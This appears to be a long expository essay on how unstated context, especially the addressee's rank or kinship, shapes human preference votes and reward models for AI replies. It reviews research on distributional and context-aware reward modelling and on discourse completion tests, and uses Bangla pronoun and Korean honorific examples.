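Two teams comparing *apni* with *tumi* could both vote 60% for *tumi* for different reasons. On the first team, everyone agrees on when to use each form, but 40% picture an uncle and 60% a classmate. On the second, everyone pictures the same slightly older colleague, but 40% like formality and 60% find it stuffy.

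A developer should have the first team's model find out who will read the message, and the second team's model learn how formal the asker likes to be. But the two teams' stored triplets are identical, and more votes would only make the 60% estimate more precise. Pukdee and colleagues make the same point more generally, that comparison data encode how likely each reply is to win, whatever produced the choices.

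Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that forced, anonymous choices cannot show why raters are evenly split. Every rater might be wavering, half might firmly support each side, or nobody might see a better reply but everyone has to pick one. They also prove that two additions to the data can distinguish these cases. Letting raters abstain shows how often they have no preference, and asking the same person twice shows how firm the disagreement is. With a 60–40 split, for example, two different raters will disagree 48% of the time. If all raters hold firm views, none will contradict herself on a second vote, but if they all waver in the same way, each will contradict herself 48% of the time.

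Even these additions would not distinguish the two teams, because a rater who always pictures her uncle is as consistent as one who always prefers formality. If a rater pictures her uncle on Monday and a classmate on Friday, her votes will look random, although she applied a clear rule both times. To tell these cases apart, the developers have to record whom each rater pictured or tell raters who the addressee is.

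Researchers who study real disagreements also have difficulty identifying their causes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers labeled the likely causes in samples of these cases, often giving more than one for the same pair. The request was underspecified in 20% of the MultiPref cases and 22% of the HelpSteer2 ones, and aesthetic tastes differed in 14% and 22%. When three of the researchers labeled the same cases independently, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement). They were inferring the causes from the text, and the text of our Saturday request would not show whether a rater chose *apni* because they imagined writing to an uncle or because they love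 formality.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how reward models handle such pairs. Their models favoured one reply about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, though in theory a split vote should produce a small gap between the scores. This happened even when the researchers trained the models on every individual vote instead of the majority's choice.

### Learning a spread of scores

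Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a repair in the same 2023 paper, distributional preference learning. Their reward model gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single number. One version uses a bell curve with a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed list of values. Training makes the recorded choices probable when the model draws one score for each reply at random and the higher score wins. For the bell curves, the formula is

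P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)))

where μ is a reply's mean score, σ² is its variance and Φ turns the result into a probability using the standard normal distribution. A wide range warns that something outside the data may affect how good the reply is. To summarise a whole dataset, the researchers calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies. The remainder is their estimate of the effect of hidden context.

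They tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Raters had chosen the more helpful reply in half of its comparisons and the less harmful reply in the other half. Mixing the halves made the raters' instruction a hidden context. With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpful half and 0.77 for the harmless half, but 0.53 for the mixture.

The spread can also help a model avoid risky replies. The researchers scored each reply by the bottom 1% of its range, which penalises replies that might be very bad. On jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chat model into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time, against 13.4% for the cautious version with a fixed list of values. The cautious version was slightly less accurate at picking the more helpful reply to harmless requests, at 66.2% against 68.2%.

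The method can show that something is missing, but it cannot identify what. A wide spread for *apni* might come from age, region, taste or a confusing instruction. The method can also mislead a cautious developer who scores each pronoun by its worst outcome. One solution that reproduces our original votes exactly gives *apni* the highest score on the list with 40% probability and the lowest with 60%, while *tumi* and *tui* always fall in between. This spread correctly shows that *apni* depends on something hidden. But the developer would now rank *apni* last, even though its largest penalty, 2, is the smallest of the three, because the votes show that *apni* loses with a peer without showing that the loss is minor.

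Later work has improved the method without removing this difficulty. Zhang and colleagues trained distributional models on all the individual votes. These models were better than standard reward models at identifying pairs on which raters disagreed, with an AUROC 0.16 higher (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows the distribution of scores to have several peaks, and finds multiple peaks more often where human ratings conflict more.

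Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, address a flaw in the bell-curve version. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the size of the spread. The researchers add two labels to individual replies, one for whether the reply meets a low standard of quality and one for whether it meets a high standard. They prove that these labels are enough to determine both the mean and the variance.

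Labels like these could supply some of the missing information about the harm a draft could do, since an insulting draft would fail even the low standard. But in the experiments, the labels came from other reward models or AI judges, which would have no more information about the addressee than the human raters had.

### Giving the reward model the context

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) takes a more direct approach, giving the reward model the context along with the request and the replies. This splits the task into finding the right context and judging the replies in that context.

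They prove a limit on the total error, meaning the difference between the true gap in value between two replies and the gap the model predicts:

total error ≤ error in the true context + change caused by using the guessed context

Suppose *apni* is really 4 points better than *tumi* for an elder. Given that the addressee is an elder, a model predicts a lead of 3, which is an error of 1. If the relationship is hidden and the model treats the addressee as a peer, it predicts that *tumi* leads by 2, which is an error of 6. Five of those points come from the wrong addressee. Stating that the addressee is an elder removes those 5 points but leaves the remaining 1-point error.

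This works only if models use the context, so Pitis and colleagues built a dataset to test whether they do. It contains more than 20,000 examples, in pairs that share a request and two replies but have opposite contexts and opposite right answers. In one pair, the request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class should get the essay about vitamins and history, and a student entering a business competition should get the one about sales. A model that ignores the context will be right exactly half the time, however well it judges essays.

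GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of the time, generated the data. The contexts came in two forms. A *criterion* states what the reply should do, while a *scenario* describes the situation and leaves the model to infer what kind of reply fits. In checks of 100 examples each, people agreed with the intended answer 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
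|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral model after training on the reversal pairs | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

The scenario column is the most relevant to relationships, because "the message is for her grandfather" is a scenario, whereas "use *apni*" is close to a criterion. The models without special training did much better when the context stated what to look for than when they had to infer it. Training on reversal pairs nearly closed this gap, although the test used the same kind of data, which gave the trained model an advantage. On a separate set of comparisons built from another team's system prompts, the trained model scored 78.7%, compared with 67.9% for the original Mistral model.

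The researchers also found that models failed to follow very explicit instructions. They added a note saying that poor replies should get higher ratings, which should have reversed most choices. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, the original Mistral model still agreed with the ordinary human preference 64.8% of the time. The trained version agreed 51.8% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 39.3%, both well above the zero that a complete reversal would produce.

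A fixed user profile helped less than a scenario. Pitis and colleagues invented five users and had GPT-4 Turbo choose replies on behalf of each. The trained model matched 80.3% of these choices with the profile and 52.8% without it. With profiles that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from 32 of a user's earlier choices, it matched 76.2%. Profiles are useful for stable tastes, but a profile, like those in PRISM, stays the same whoever the addressee is.

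These results come from synthetic, mainly English data, and the contexts mostly concern what a reply should contain. They show that a reward model can learn to reverse its judgment when the context changes, but they don't test whether it can judge forms of address, such as the right way to address a Bengali uncle.

More recently, researchers have tried to infer the context. *MiCRo* (2025) learns several Bradley-Terry models, one for each hidden group of preferences, and weights them according to the request. This could help if the request contains the word "Professor". If the request is only "Are you coming on Saturday?", the weights will be the same for every addressee.

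*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) studies reward models that receive examples of a user's past choices. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels in some of these examples, the models rarely changed their predictions. The examples did improve accuracy during training, so the models were using them, but apparently they made little use of which reply the user had preferred. Developers who add relationships to their data should run a similar check by changing "grandfather" to "little brother", and nothing else, to see whether the scores reverse.

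### The same pronouns with the addressee stated

We can now refit the Bangla example with the addressee given to both the raters and the reward model. For an elder, *apni* wins two comparisons, *tumi* one and *tui* none. For a peer, *tumi* wins two, *tui* one and *apni* none. For a close younger person, *tui* wins two, *tumi* one and *apni* none. Borda count still determines the order, but now separately for each relationship. The model picks the right pronoun every time, so the expected penalty for a wrong pronoun falls to zero.

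That reduction depends on users stating the addressee as well. If half of them do, and the rest have the same mix of addressees and receive *apni*, the expected loss is 0.60. When users don't state the addressee, the model could ask who the message is for or average its scores over the likely addressees. Developers could base that average on the people users actually write to, which would be better than using whoever the raters imagined. They would still need to measure how serious each mistake is, because even when raters know the addressee is an elder, their unanimous votes against *tumi* and *tui* do not show that one is a slip and the other an insult.

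Stating the addressee also helps developers find out why raters disagreed. If a 60–40 vote becomes nearly unanimous once everyone knows the message is for an uncle, most of the disagreement came from raters picturing different recipients. If the vote stays at 60–40, the raters probably differ in taste or need to know something else, such as how close the uncle is to the asker.

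## Do judgments change when context is supplied?

The most comprehensive experiment on giving context to raters of AI replies covered many kinds of context but not rank or kinship. Context changed which AI model people preferred, though mostly when the models had also seen the context and written different replies. Psychologists have varied the relationship itself and found consistent effects, but their participants judged people's behaviour rather than AI replies.

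### Filling in what a request leaves out

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,580 requests from five collections that researchers use to compare AI models. GPT-4o labeled 76% of the requests open-ended and 18% incomplete (for example, "What is the best team in the league?"). Three AI models then classified each request by whether it needed more context, and all three classified 1,881 as needing it.

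The researchers wrote the context as follow-up questions and answers, as if the AI model had asked before replying. For "Is coffee good for you?", one question might be "Do you have hypertension?", with the answer "Yes". AI models also wrote these, about nine per request. When 251 people checked the context for 154 of the requests, they judged about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the sets of possible answers realistic.

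There were three settings. In the usual one, neither the models nor the raters see the context. In the second, the models answer without the context and only the raters see it, as when a rater learns that the Saturday message is for a boss after the drafts are written. In the third, both the models and the raters see it, so the result also depends on how well each model uses it.

Three people judged the responses to each of 100 requests, for three pairs of models in all three settings, for a total of 2,700 human ratings. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the scores are no longer useful for choosing a model, but they still show how much context can change a judgment.

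### More agreement, but not much more

| Who saw the context | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.7% | 66.0% | 71.3% |
| Raters only | 75.0% | 71.3% | 74.0% |
| Models and raters | 76.0% | 74.7% | 74.3% |

These figures are the share of human ratings that matched the majority for each item. Agreement rose in every column, but the only statistically significant gain was the 8.7 points for Claude and Llama when both models and raters had the context.

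The measure makes agreement look higher than it is. Three raters who choose the same reply score 100%, and a two-to-one split scores 67%. Raters choosing at random between the two replies would average 75%, or 63% if they could also choose a tie. The human figures are not far from what guessing would produce, with or without context.

Only the raters with context had to mark whether each reply satisfied each follow-up answer before choosing, and this checklist may have produced some of the extra agreement. When the two replies satisfied different numbers of answers, agreement was between 77% and 83%. This is encouraging for relationship context, because an answer like "it's for my boss" would decide between a deferential draft and a familiar one.

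Context increased agreement more among AI raters, by up to 10.9 points, and all their increases were significant. But their instructions told them to choose the reply that used more of the context, so part of their agreement was about which reply did that.

### Which model wins

In the table below, each cell gives the percentage of human majority verdicts that each model won. The remainder were ties.

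| Who saw the context | GPT-4o – Gemini | Claude – Llama | Gemma – Jamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40.24 – 48.78 | 58.75 – 37.50 | 38.82 – 54.12 |
| Raters only | 40.86 – 50.54 | 45.88 – 36.47 | 36.67 – 50.00 |
| Models and raters | 52.75 – 32.97 | 55.55 – 24.44 | 49.43 – 34.48 |

When both the models and the raters had the context, GPT-4o's win rate rose from 40.24% to 52.75% and Gemini 1.5 Flash's fell from 48.78% to 32.97%, so GPT-4o overtook Gemini. Gemma and Jamba also changed places. Neither reversal happened when only the raters had the context. They still preferred Gemini to GPT-4o by about the same margin, so GPT-4o probably won later because it made better use of the context. These percentages correspond to small counts, with Gemini ahead 40 wins to 33 without context, a gap that chance could easily produce, and GPT-4o ahead 48 to 30 with it.

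Giving context only to the raters most clearly affected the comparison between Claude and Llama. Claude's lead shrank from 21 points to 9, and ties rose from about 4% to 18%. AI raters reacted more strongly than human raters. When only the raters had context, the AI raters raised GPT-4o from 39% to 54% and put it ahead of Gemini, which the human raters did not do. AI raters are therefore a doubtful substitute for people in measuring how much context matters.

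The same caution applies to *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), which kept the replies fixed and changed only the information given to the judge. The judge, another AI model called o3, assessed the safety of health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It rated the advice 5 out of 7 without a user profile, but 3 when given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, for instance someone poor, isolated and chronically ill. That is a much larger change than Malaviya and colleagues found in people, perhaps because the profiles described the very circumstances that make ordinary advice dangerous.

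More context can also make replies worse. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test with newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. The researchers kept judgments from 87 people, who compared two replies to requests from their own ChatGPT histories, one that used stored facts about them and one that did not. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the reply with personal facts 38.7% of the time and the reply without them 41.9% of the time. When the instructions pushed the model to use personal facts wherever it could, those figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The raters already knew their own circumstances, so the stored facts informed only the model, which often used them where they weren't wanted. Giving a model the asker's job title could similarly make its draft of a note to her sister worse.

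Malaviya and colleagues also sorted the reasons raters gave. With context, the share of reasons about "surface-level" qualities fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, and reasons about content became more common. This looks like an improvement for most requests, but the surface category included tone and style, and the rater needs to judge the Saturday message on its tone.

### Whom the default reply suits

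When a request gives no context, a model still has to write for some kind of reader. To find out which kind, Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o answer requests without context and had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant each answer would be to different readers. For culture, Gemini rated the same answer from 1 to 5 for readers from Western, Eastern, Indigenous and multicultural backgrounds. The default answers seemed to suit Western readers, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults best.

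This finding is tentative. Malaviya and colleagues asked people to rate the answers to 75 requests, 25 each for age, culture and income, and compared their ratings with Gemini's. The correlations were 0.651 for age, 0.531 for culture and 0.276 for income, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking. They call this weak to moderate and say the conclusion needs stronger support. Most participants in their human studies also came from the United States and Britain, so they may have known little about what a reader in Dhaka or Seoul would find relevant.

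The list of context types behind this analysis has twelve entries, none of which is rank or kinship. It includes age group, but only as the age of the readers an answer should suit, and a request for a 60-year-old reader could come from her daughter or her employer. The options for "intended audience" are the general public, children, students and professionals, which indicate how much the readers know but not their standing relative to the asker. The list also includes "style", with options such as formal and informal. Specifying the style would help a rater choose between the Saturday drafts, but only by telling her which tone to prefer. Malaviya and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive.

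### Changing only the relationship

Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, varied the relationship and kept the act the same. Participants read 16 short stories about two people who might share food. Each story described their relationship as maximally formal, somewhat formal, somewhat intimate or maximally intimate. In one story, the two are at a food truck with a burrito, and they might walk away, fetch a knife to divide it, or both bite from it. Participants rated how much the two would like the food, learned what they did, and then rated their liking again.

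In the main version, with 481 participants, the story also said how hard it would be to share without contact, for example whether utensils were nearby. Biting from the same burrito raised participants' estimate of how much the pair wanted it, especially if their relationship was formal. Walking away lowered the estimate, especially if they were intimate. In another version, with 237 participants, the story didn't mention utensils, so participants also had to guess about them. When a formal pair bit from the same burrito, participants were more inclined to think that a knife had been hard to get.

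The researchers explain these results with a simple cost. An act is uncomfortable in proportion to how much it exposes people to each other, and intimacy reduces the discomfort:

discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

I is intimacy on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy grows. If sharing bites has a risk of 0.8 and γ is 1, the discomfort is 0.08 for a couple with an intimacy of 0.9 and 0.72 for new colleagues with an intimacy of 0.1. The colleagues must therefore have had a strong reason to share, such as great hunger or no knife. Predictions from a model with this term had a correlation of 0.991 with the average changes in people's ratings. A version without it predicted nearly the same ratings for every relationship.

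In two further experiments, with 239 and 120 participants, people also reasoned in the other direction. They inferred a closer relationship from the shared bites, but less so if the pair were very hungry or had no easy alternative. Raters may similarly infer a relationship from the drafts they compare. A rater could well imagine a friend as the recipient of "Can't make it Saturday, sorry!" and a boss as the recipient of the apologetic draft, so both would seem fine to her.

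These experiments show that a few words about a relationship can change how people interpret an act, but not that the same words would change a choice between two AI replies. The participants were adults in the United States who judged appetite and effort in stories set there. The researchers leave social rank and other cultures to future work. Their scale also mixes power with distance, since its examples of formal relationships included an employee, a religious leader and a new acquaintance.

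*Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the effects of rank and kinship. Participants imagined being wronged by their parents, superiors, colleagues or a salesperson. In one scenario, the participant does 80% of a job but the other party hands over only half the pay. The 454 Chinese participants judged the wrongs least immoral when parents committed them and most immoral when a salesperson did. Ratings for superiors and colleagues did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no evidence that rank alone mattered. Among 236 Chinese students who judged a wider range of wrongs, superiors received the harshest ratings, but the gap from parents was only 0.24 on a seven-point scale.

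Ding and colleagues compared 301 Chinese and 273 American participants and found that the relationship affected the Chinese participants' judgments more. They judged superiors, colleagues and salespeople more strictly than the Americans did, and parents more leniently. A developer therefore can't measure the effect of "your father" or "your boss" in one country and assume it is the same elsewhere.

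### Does a rater without context have a view?

A rater who reads the Saturday request without context may have no opinion about the drafts until someone asks her. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, distinguish two ways this can happen. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to say something. A *constructed preference* is an opinion formed on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so it may be different a week later.

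Ghafouri and colleagues draw some of their evidence from PRISM, where participants occasionally scored an identical reply more than once. When a chatbot answered "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?", one participant scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call the greeting scores a non-attitude and the Kanye scores a constructed preference, because a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive. They found 44 cases in which scores for the same reply differed by at least 15 points, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

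The researchers based those labels on their own view of which topics people can care about. They reason that nobody has a real preference about a greeting, which is plausible in English. But a Korean speaker says *annyeong* to a friend and *annyeonghaseyo* to a stranger, and could object strongly to the wrong one. Some of the changes also have a simpler possible explanation. PRISM participants often scored several replies side by side, so the same greeting may have looked better next to a poor reply than next to a good one.

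For the *PluriHarms* dataset (2026), people in the United States rated how harmful various English requests to an AI model were. Ghafouri and colleagues used these ratings to simulate small teams, repeatedly drawing five raters and counting a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50 out of 100. When they removed the less consistent raters, the majority's verdict of harmful or harmless flipped for 18.6% of the requests.

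The 18.6% figure shows that the choice of raters can decide the label. It does not show that nearly a fifth of the original labels reflected no opinion. The researchers measured inconsistency by how widely a person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of her scores. A careful rater who finds some questions about self-harm dangerous and others harmless will give widely varying scores, even if she would repeat every one of them tomorrow. The raters also differed systematically, with the more consistent half giving harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

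Scores that change when only the wording changes are better evidence that raters construct their judgments as they answer. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of PluriHarms requests that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

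If the addressee isn't stated, a rater with a firm rule may also vote inconsistently because she pictures different people on different days. Stating the addressee should make her votes more consistent.

Supplying context will probably not make judgments perfectly consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same replies to their own requests again after three days. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases (68%), even though they knew exactly what they had meant by their requests. The figure was 74% where they had first called one reply much better. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but a developer should not expect strangers to be completely consistent just because an item now mentions a boss.

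### What a direct test of rank and kinship would need

In *An EEG Analysis of Honorification in Japanese*, people accepted sentences with a fitting honorific verb far more often than those with the wrong one. For *Eye-tracking context formality effects in German and Japanese sentence processing*, Pescuma, Haneda and colleagues (2025) wrote 32 sets of Japanese sentences that paired a higher- or lower-status person, such as a teacher or a student, with a respectful or humble verb. For "look", the respectful *goran ni naru* suits the teacher and the humble *haiken suru* suits the student. Because each verb is right for one person and wrong for the other, a reader's general preference for one verb cannot explain the results.

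A test with AI replies could use the same crossed design, much as Pitis and colleagues did when they paired contexts that reverse the right answer. Every group of raters would have to see the same drafts, which would differ only in register. One group would learn that the Saturday message is for a department head, and another that it is for a close friend. A third group would not be told the addressee and, after choosing a draft, would say whom they had pictured. No group should have to fill in a checklist before choosing. Some raters could also be given an irrelevant fact, such as that Saturday's event is indoors, to check whether any added detail has the same effect.

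A department head and a close friend differ in both power and social distance, so the test would also need a department head the asker has known for ten years and a colleague of equal rank who started on Monday. Kinship needs its own comparisons, such as an older and a younger cousin. In Hindi, the test could also compare a father's older and younger brothers.

The raters should be native speakers who grew up with the forms in question, and they should come from several countries, because Ding and colleagues' Chinese and American participants responded so differently. Raters should be able to declare a tie, say how rude the rejected draft would be, and judge some items again a few days later.

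Such a test would not need to be very large if relationships matter as much as linguists suggest. Suppose 60% of raters choose the deferential draft without context and 90% choose it when told it is for a department head. About 30 raters in each group would give the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. If the second figure is only 75%, each group would need about 150 raters. Either way, the test would have to cover many requests, because a result from the Saturday message alone might depend on quirks of those two drafts.

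## How can a comparison item state the roles?

The discourse completion test, which linguists use to study politeness, is the closest existing model for a comparison item with stated roles. Researchers describe a situation on paper, including who is speaking to whom, and ask people what they would say. This lets them see how many people respond to the same situation, which rarely happens in ordinary life.

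### The discourse completion test

A typical item in a discourse completion test has a short description and a blank space for the answer. Labben's *Reconsidering the development of the discourse completion test in interlanguage pragmatics* reports that researchers have used this test more than any other to evaluate how learners apologise, refuse or make requests in a foreign language. It also reports harsh criticism of the test, mainly for failing to capture how people really talk.

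In the multiple-choice form, people choose the best thing to say from a list. With two options, this is almost a comparison item with stated roles. The main difference is that a language test has an answer key, while AI developers use raters' choices to find out the answer.

*Evaluating Six Measures of EFL Learners' Pragmatic Competence* (Enochs and Yoshitake-Strain, 1999) reprints two items about a vase. In the first, you are collecting rent from a recently arrived housemate and knock over a small, empty vase, which does not break. In the second, you are handing a job application to a manager and spill the vase's water over a pile of papers. You need to apologise both times, but in the second the manager has power over you and the damage is greater. A few sentences are enough to make both differences clear.

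A multiple-choice item can also leave the roles out. Setoguchi (2008), in *Multiple-Choice Discourse Completion Tasks in Japanese English Language Assessment*, describes a listening exam that about 500,000 applicants to Japanese universities took each year. They heard a short dialogue and chose the next line, usually without knowing who was speaking or where. In one item, a man says he has started reading a really good book. The correct reply is "Really? What's it about?", and "Sure, I'll lend it to you when I'm done" is wrong because nobody has asked to borrow the book. The exam can omit the roles because its wrong answers contradict the dialogue or come at the wrong point in it, whereas two drafts of the Saturday message that differ only in register contain no such errors.

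### Does more detail change what people say?

Billmyer and Varghese (2000), in *Investigating Instrument-based Pragmatic Variability*, tested how fuller descriptions of a situation affected requests by native and non-native speakers of English. The brief descriptions already gave the roles, the setting and the people's social status. The enriched ones added details such as the physical surroundings, the purpose of the request and more about the people.

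Both groups made significantly longer and more elaborate requests when they had the enriched descriptions. But the extra detail didn't change how directly they asked. They used the same basic strategies, such as asking "Could you…?" instead of giving an order, and about as many softening words within the request itself. Both versions stated the roles, so this comparison can't show what effect stating them has. It does suggest that a developer who has already included the roles may gain little from another paragraph of background.

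Mohammad Hosseinpur, Lowni and Lowni (2022), in *Does Interlanguage Pragmatic Measure Enhancement Change the Data Pattern?*, reused the two sets of descriptions with 30 Iranian learners of English and got a different result. They had recorded 15 sessions of the learners' classes, so they could compare test answers with requests the same learners made in class. Each row below covers 108 requests.

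| Requests | Direct | Conventionally indirect | Hints | Softeners within the request | Additions around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in class | 44.4% | 35.2% | 20.4% | 32 | 88 |
| Written test, brief | 24.1% | 74.1% | 1.9% | 133 | 225 |
| Spoken test, brief | 20.4% | 75.9% | 3.7% | 124 | 222 |
| Written test, enriched | 38.9% | 49.1% | 12.0% | 152 | 170 |
| Spoken test, enriched | 46.3% | 39.8% | 13.9% | 131 | 130 |

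"Please" is a typical softener, and giving a reason is a typical addition. With the enriched descriptions, the learners asked about as directly as they did in class. They also used fewer additions than with the brief descriptions, whereas Billmyer and Varghese's participants became more elaborate when given more detail, so the two studies' results conflict. Mohammad Hosseinpur and colleagues always gave the brief version of the written test first, so practice may explain part of the change.

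In interviews with ten of the learners, some said that the brief descriptions had confused them about what to write and that the enriched ones gave them more confidence. This fits a warning by the American linguist Dell Hymes, whom Mohammad Hosseinpur and colleagues cite, that people without an adequate scene will each invent their own.

### How reliable are the answers?

Enochs and Yoshitake-Strain gave 25 students at a university in Tokyo six kinds of test that Thom Hudson, Emily Detmer and J. D. Brown had designed in Hawaii. Every test covered requests, refusals and apologies, with high and low levels of power, distance and imposition. The three acts and eight combinations of levels make 24 cases.

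Internal consistency in the table measures how well a student's results on half the items match those on the other half, where 1 is a perfect match. Rater agreement estimates how reliable three raters' combined scores are. The standard error is the typical error in a student's total score, which is out of 120.

| Test | Internal consistency | Rater agreement | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students predict how well they would respond | 0.96 | – | 3.0 |
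| Students hear a situation and record an answer | 0.93 | 0.80 | 2.3 |
| Students write an answer | 0.67 | 0.49 | 3.8 |
| Students choose one of three answers | 0.56 | – | 9.6 |
| Students act the scene and rate themselves | 0.93 | – | 3.8 |
| Students act the scene and others rate the video | 0.86 | 0.93 | 3.9 |

Multiple choice, the format most like a comparison item, was the least reliable. Five students who had lived abroad did better than the others on every test except multiple choice, where they did worse. Guessing may be part of the reason, since a student who knows nothing will get a third of the items right. A guesser would get half right on comparison items with only two replies, so a developer should not conclude much from a few items.

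However, these learners were working in a foreign language, and native speakers who compare drafts in their own language should be more consistent. The rater agreement figures are more relevant because those raters were native English speakers judging whether an answer was appropriate. They agreed well about the videos and poorly about the written answers. The written answers also received more similar scores overall, which makes it harder for raters to rank them the same way. Still, a text message has no voice or facial expression to help the rater, so developers should expect less agreement than researchers get from role plays.

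### What people think they would say

Fukuya and Martínez-Flor, in *The Interactive Effects of Pragmatic-Eliciting Tasks and Pragmatic Instruction*, repeat the common objection that people taking discourse completion tests report what they believe they would say. The Iranian learners' results support this objection. They used about four times as many softeners in the tests as in class, and the enriched descriptions did not reduce the number. Mohammad Hosseinpur and colleagues suggest that the learners used more softeners in the tests partly because they had more time to think than in conversation and treated the task as an exam.

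People may also prefer different wording when they choose a message than when they write one. Mohammad Hosseinpur and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Kenneth Rose in which Japanese participants favoured direct requests when they wrote their own, but indirect ones when they picked from a list. If raters do the same with an AI model's drafts, their votes could train it to be too polite, even when the item states the roles perfectly.

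The problem should be smaller for messages that people also write in real life. *Pragmatic Usage in Academic Email Requests* compares real emails with the test answers of 12 people who had sent such emails. The real requests were longer, but did not differ significantly in how often people gave reasons or in whether they framed the request around themselves or the reader. Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. *A Study of Comparing Speech Act Data* describes earlier research in which written tests differed from real academic advising sessions in their politeness strategies, but differed little overall from role plays.

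A rater who compares two drafts judges finished messages, much as the asker will before sending one, so she doesn't have to invent anything. But she has nothing at stake, since no boss will be annoyed with her over the message.

### Hymes's checklist

Hymes drew up a list of what an observer needs to know to understand a piece of talk, and arranged it so that the initials spell SPEAKING. For the Saturday message, it might look like this:

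| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and scene | Time, place and occasion | A Thursday evening, two days before a hike |
| Participants | Who speaks, who listens and how they are related | An employee and his department head |
| Ends | What the speaker wants | To decline without causing offence |
| Act sequence | What came before and what comes next | The head has asked whether he is coming |
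| Key | Tone or spirit | Apologetic, joking or brisk |
| Instrumentalities | Channel and form of language | A private text message in Korean |
| Norms | What people expect in such an exchange | How a junior employee should apologise |
| Genre | Type of communication | A short refusal |

A comparison item should leave out the key and the norms, because the rater has to supply them. An item that says "Write a respectful message to his boss" already gives the key, so the vote would show only that the rater can recognise respectful wording. For the same reason, the instrumentalities should include the language and the channel but not the register.

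### The Saturday message with its roles

The bare request was "Write a short message saying I cannot come on Saturday." A role-specified scenario for it could read:

> Minsu is 33 and works for a company in Seoul. Mr Kang, 55, has been his department head for eight years. A colleague has invited them both on a hike this Saturday, and Mr Kang has texted Minsu to ask whether he is coming. Minsu asks an AI model to write a short reply in Korean saying that he cannot come. Draft A is "*Joesonghamnida. Toyoire mot gal geot gatseumnida.*" Draft B is "*Mianhae. Toyoire mot gal geot gata.*" Which draft would be more appropriate for Minsu to send to Mr Kang?

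Both drafts mean "Sorry, I don't think I can go on Saturday." Draft A uses formal endings and an apology that Koreans mostly offer to superiors and strangers. Draft B uses the intimate style, which would be shockingly familiar coming from Minsu.

In the swapped version, Minsu has asked about the hike and Mr Kang is replying. The event, both drafts and how well the men know each other stay the same, so only the direction of power changes. Draft B should now win, because a department head can speak casually to a younger man he has managed for eight years, and *joesonghamnida* from him might sound sarcastic.

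Using both versions exposes a rater who just likes formal wording, because she will choose Draft A twice and be right only once. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, she scores zero and a rater who guesses scores 25%. Including some pairs in which the better draft should stay the same is also useful. For example, swapping Minsu and Mr Kang should make no difference if they were the same age and had joined the company together as equals.

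The drafts must not reveal the addressee. If Draft A began with *bujangnim*, the respectful title for a department head, the title would make it wrong in the swapped version regardless of its endings. The drafts should also be about the same length and contain the same information, or raters may choose the one with the better excuse.

### Should the model see the roles too?

Malaviya and colleagues gave context either to the raters alone or to both the raters and the models. When an item states the roles, the choice depends on what the developer wants to learn. If only the rater is told about Mr Kang, her vote shows which default draft happens to suit him. If the model is also given this information, her vote also shows how well the model used it.

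If the model is told who the addressee is, however, it may write two equally deferential drafts. To avoid this, the developers can have the model write one draft for Minsu and one for Mr Kang, and use both drafts in both versions of the item. Whichever method they choose, they need to store the scenario with the vote so that the reward model receives it too.

### Preference or appropriateness?

A rater who is asked "Which do you prefer?" may answer from her own taste. She may find Draft A stiff and pick Draft B, even though she would never send Draft B to her own boss. The question "Which would be more appropriate for Minsu to send to Mr Kang?" calls for her knowledge of Korean manners, which is what the item is meant to collect.

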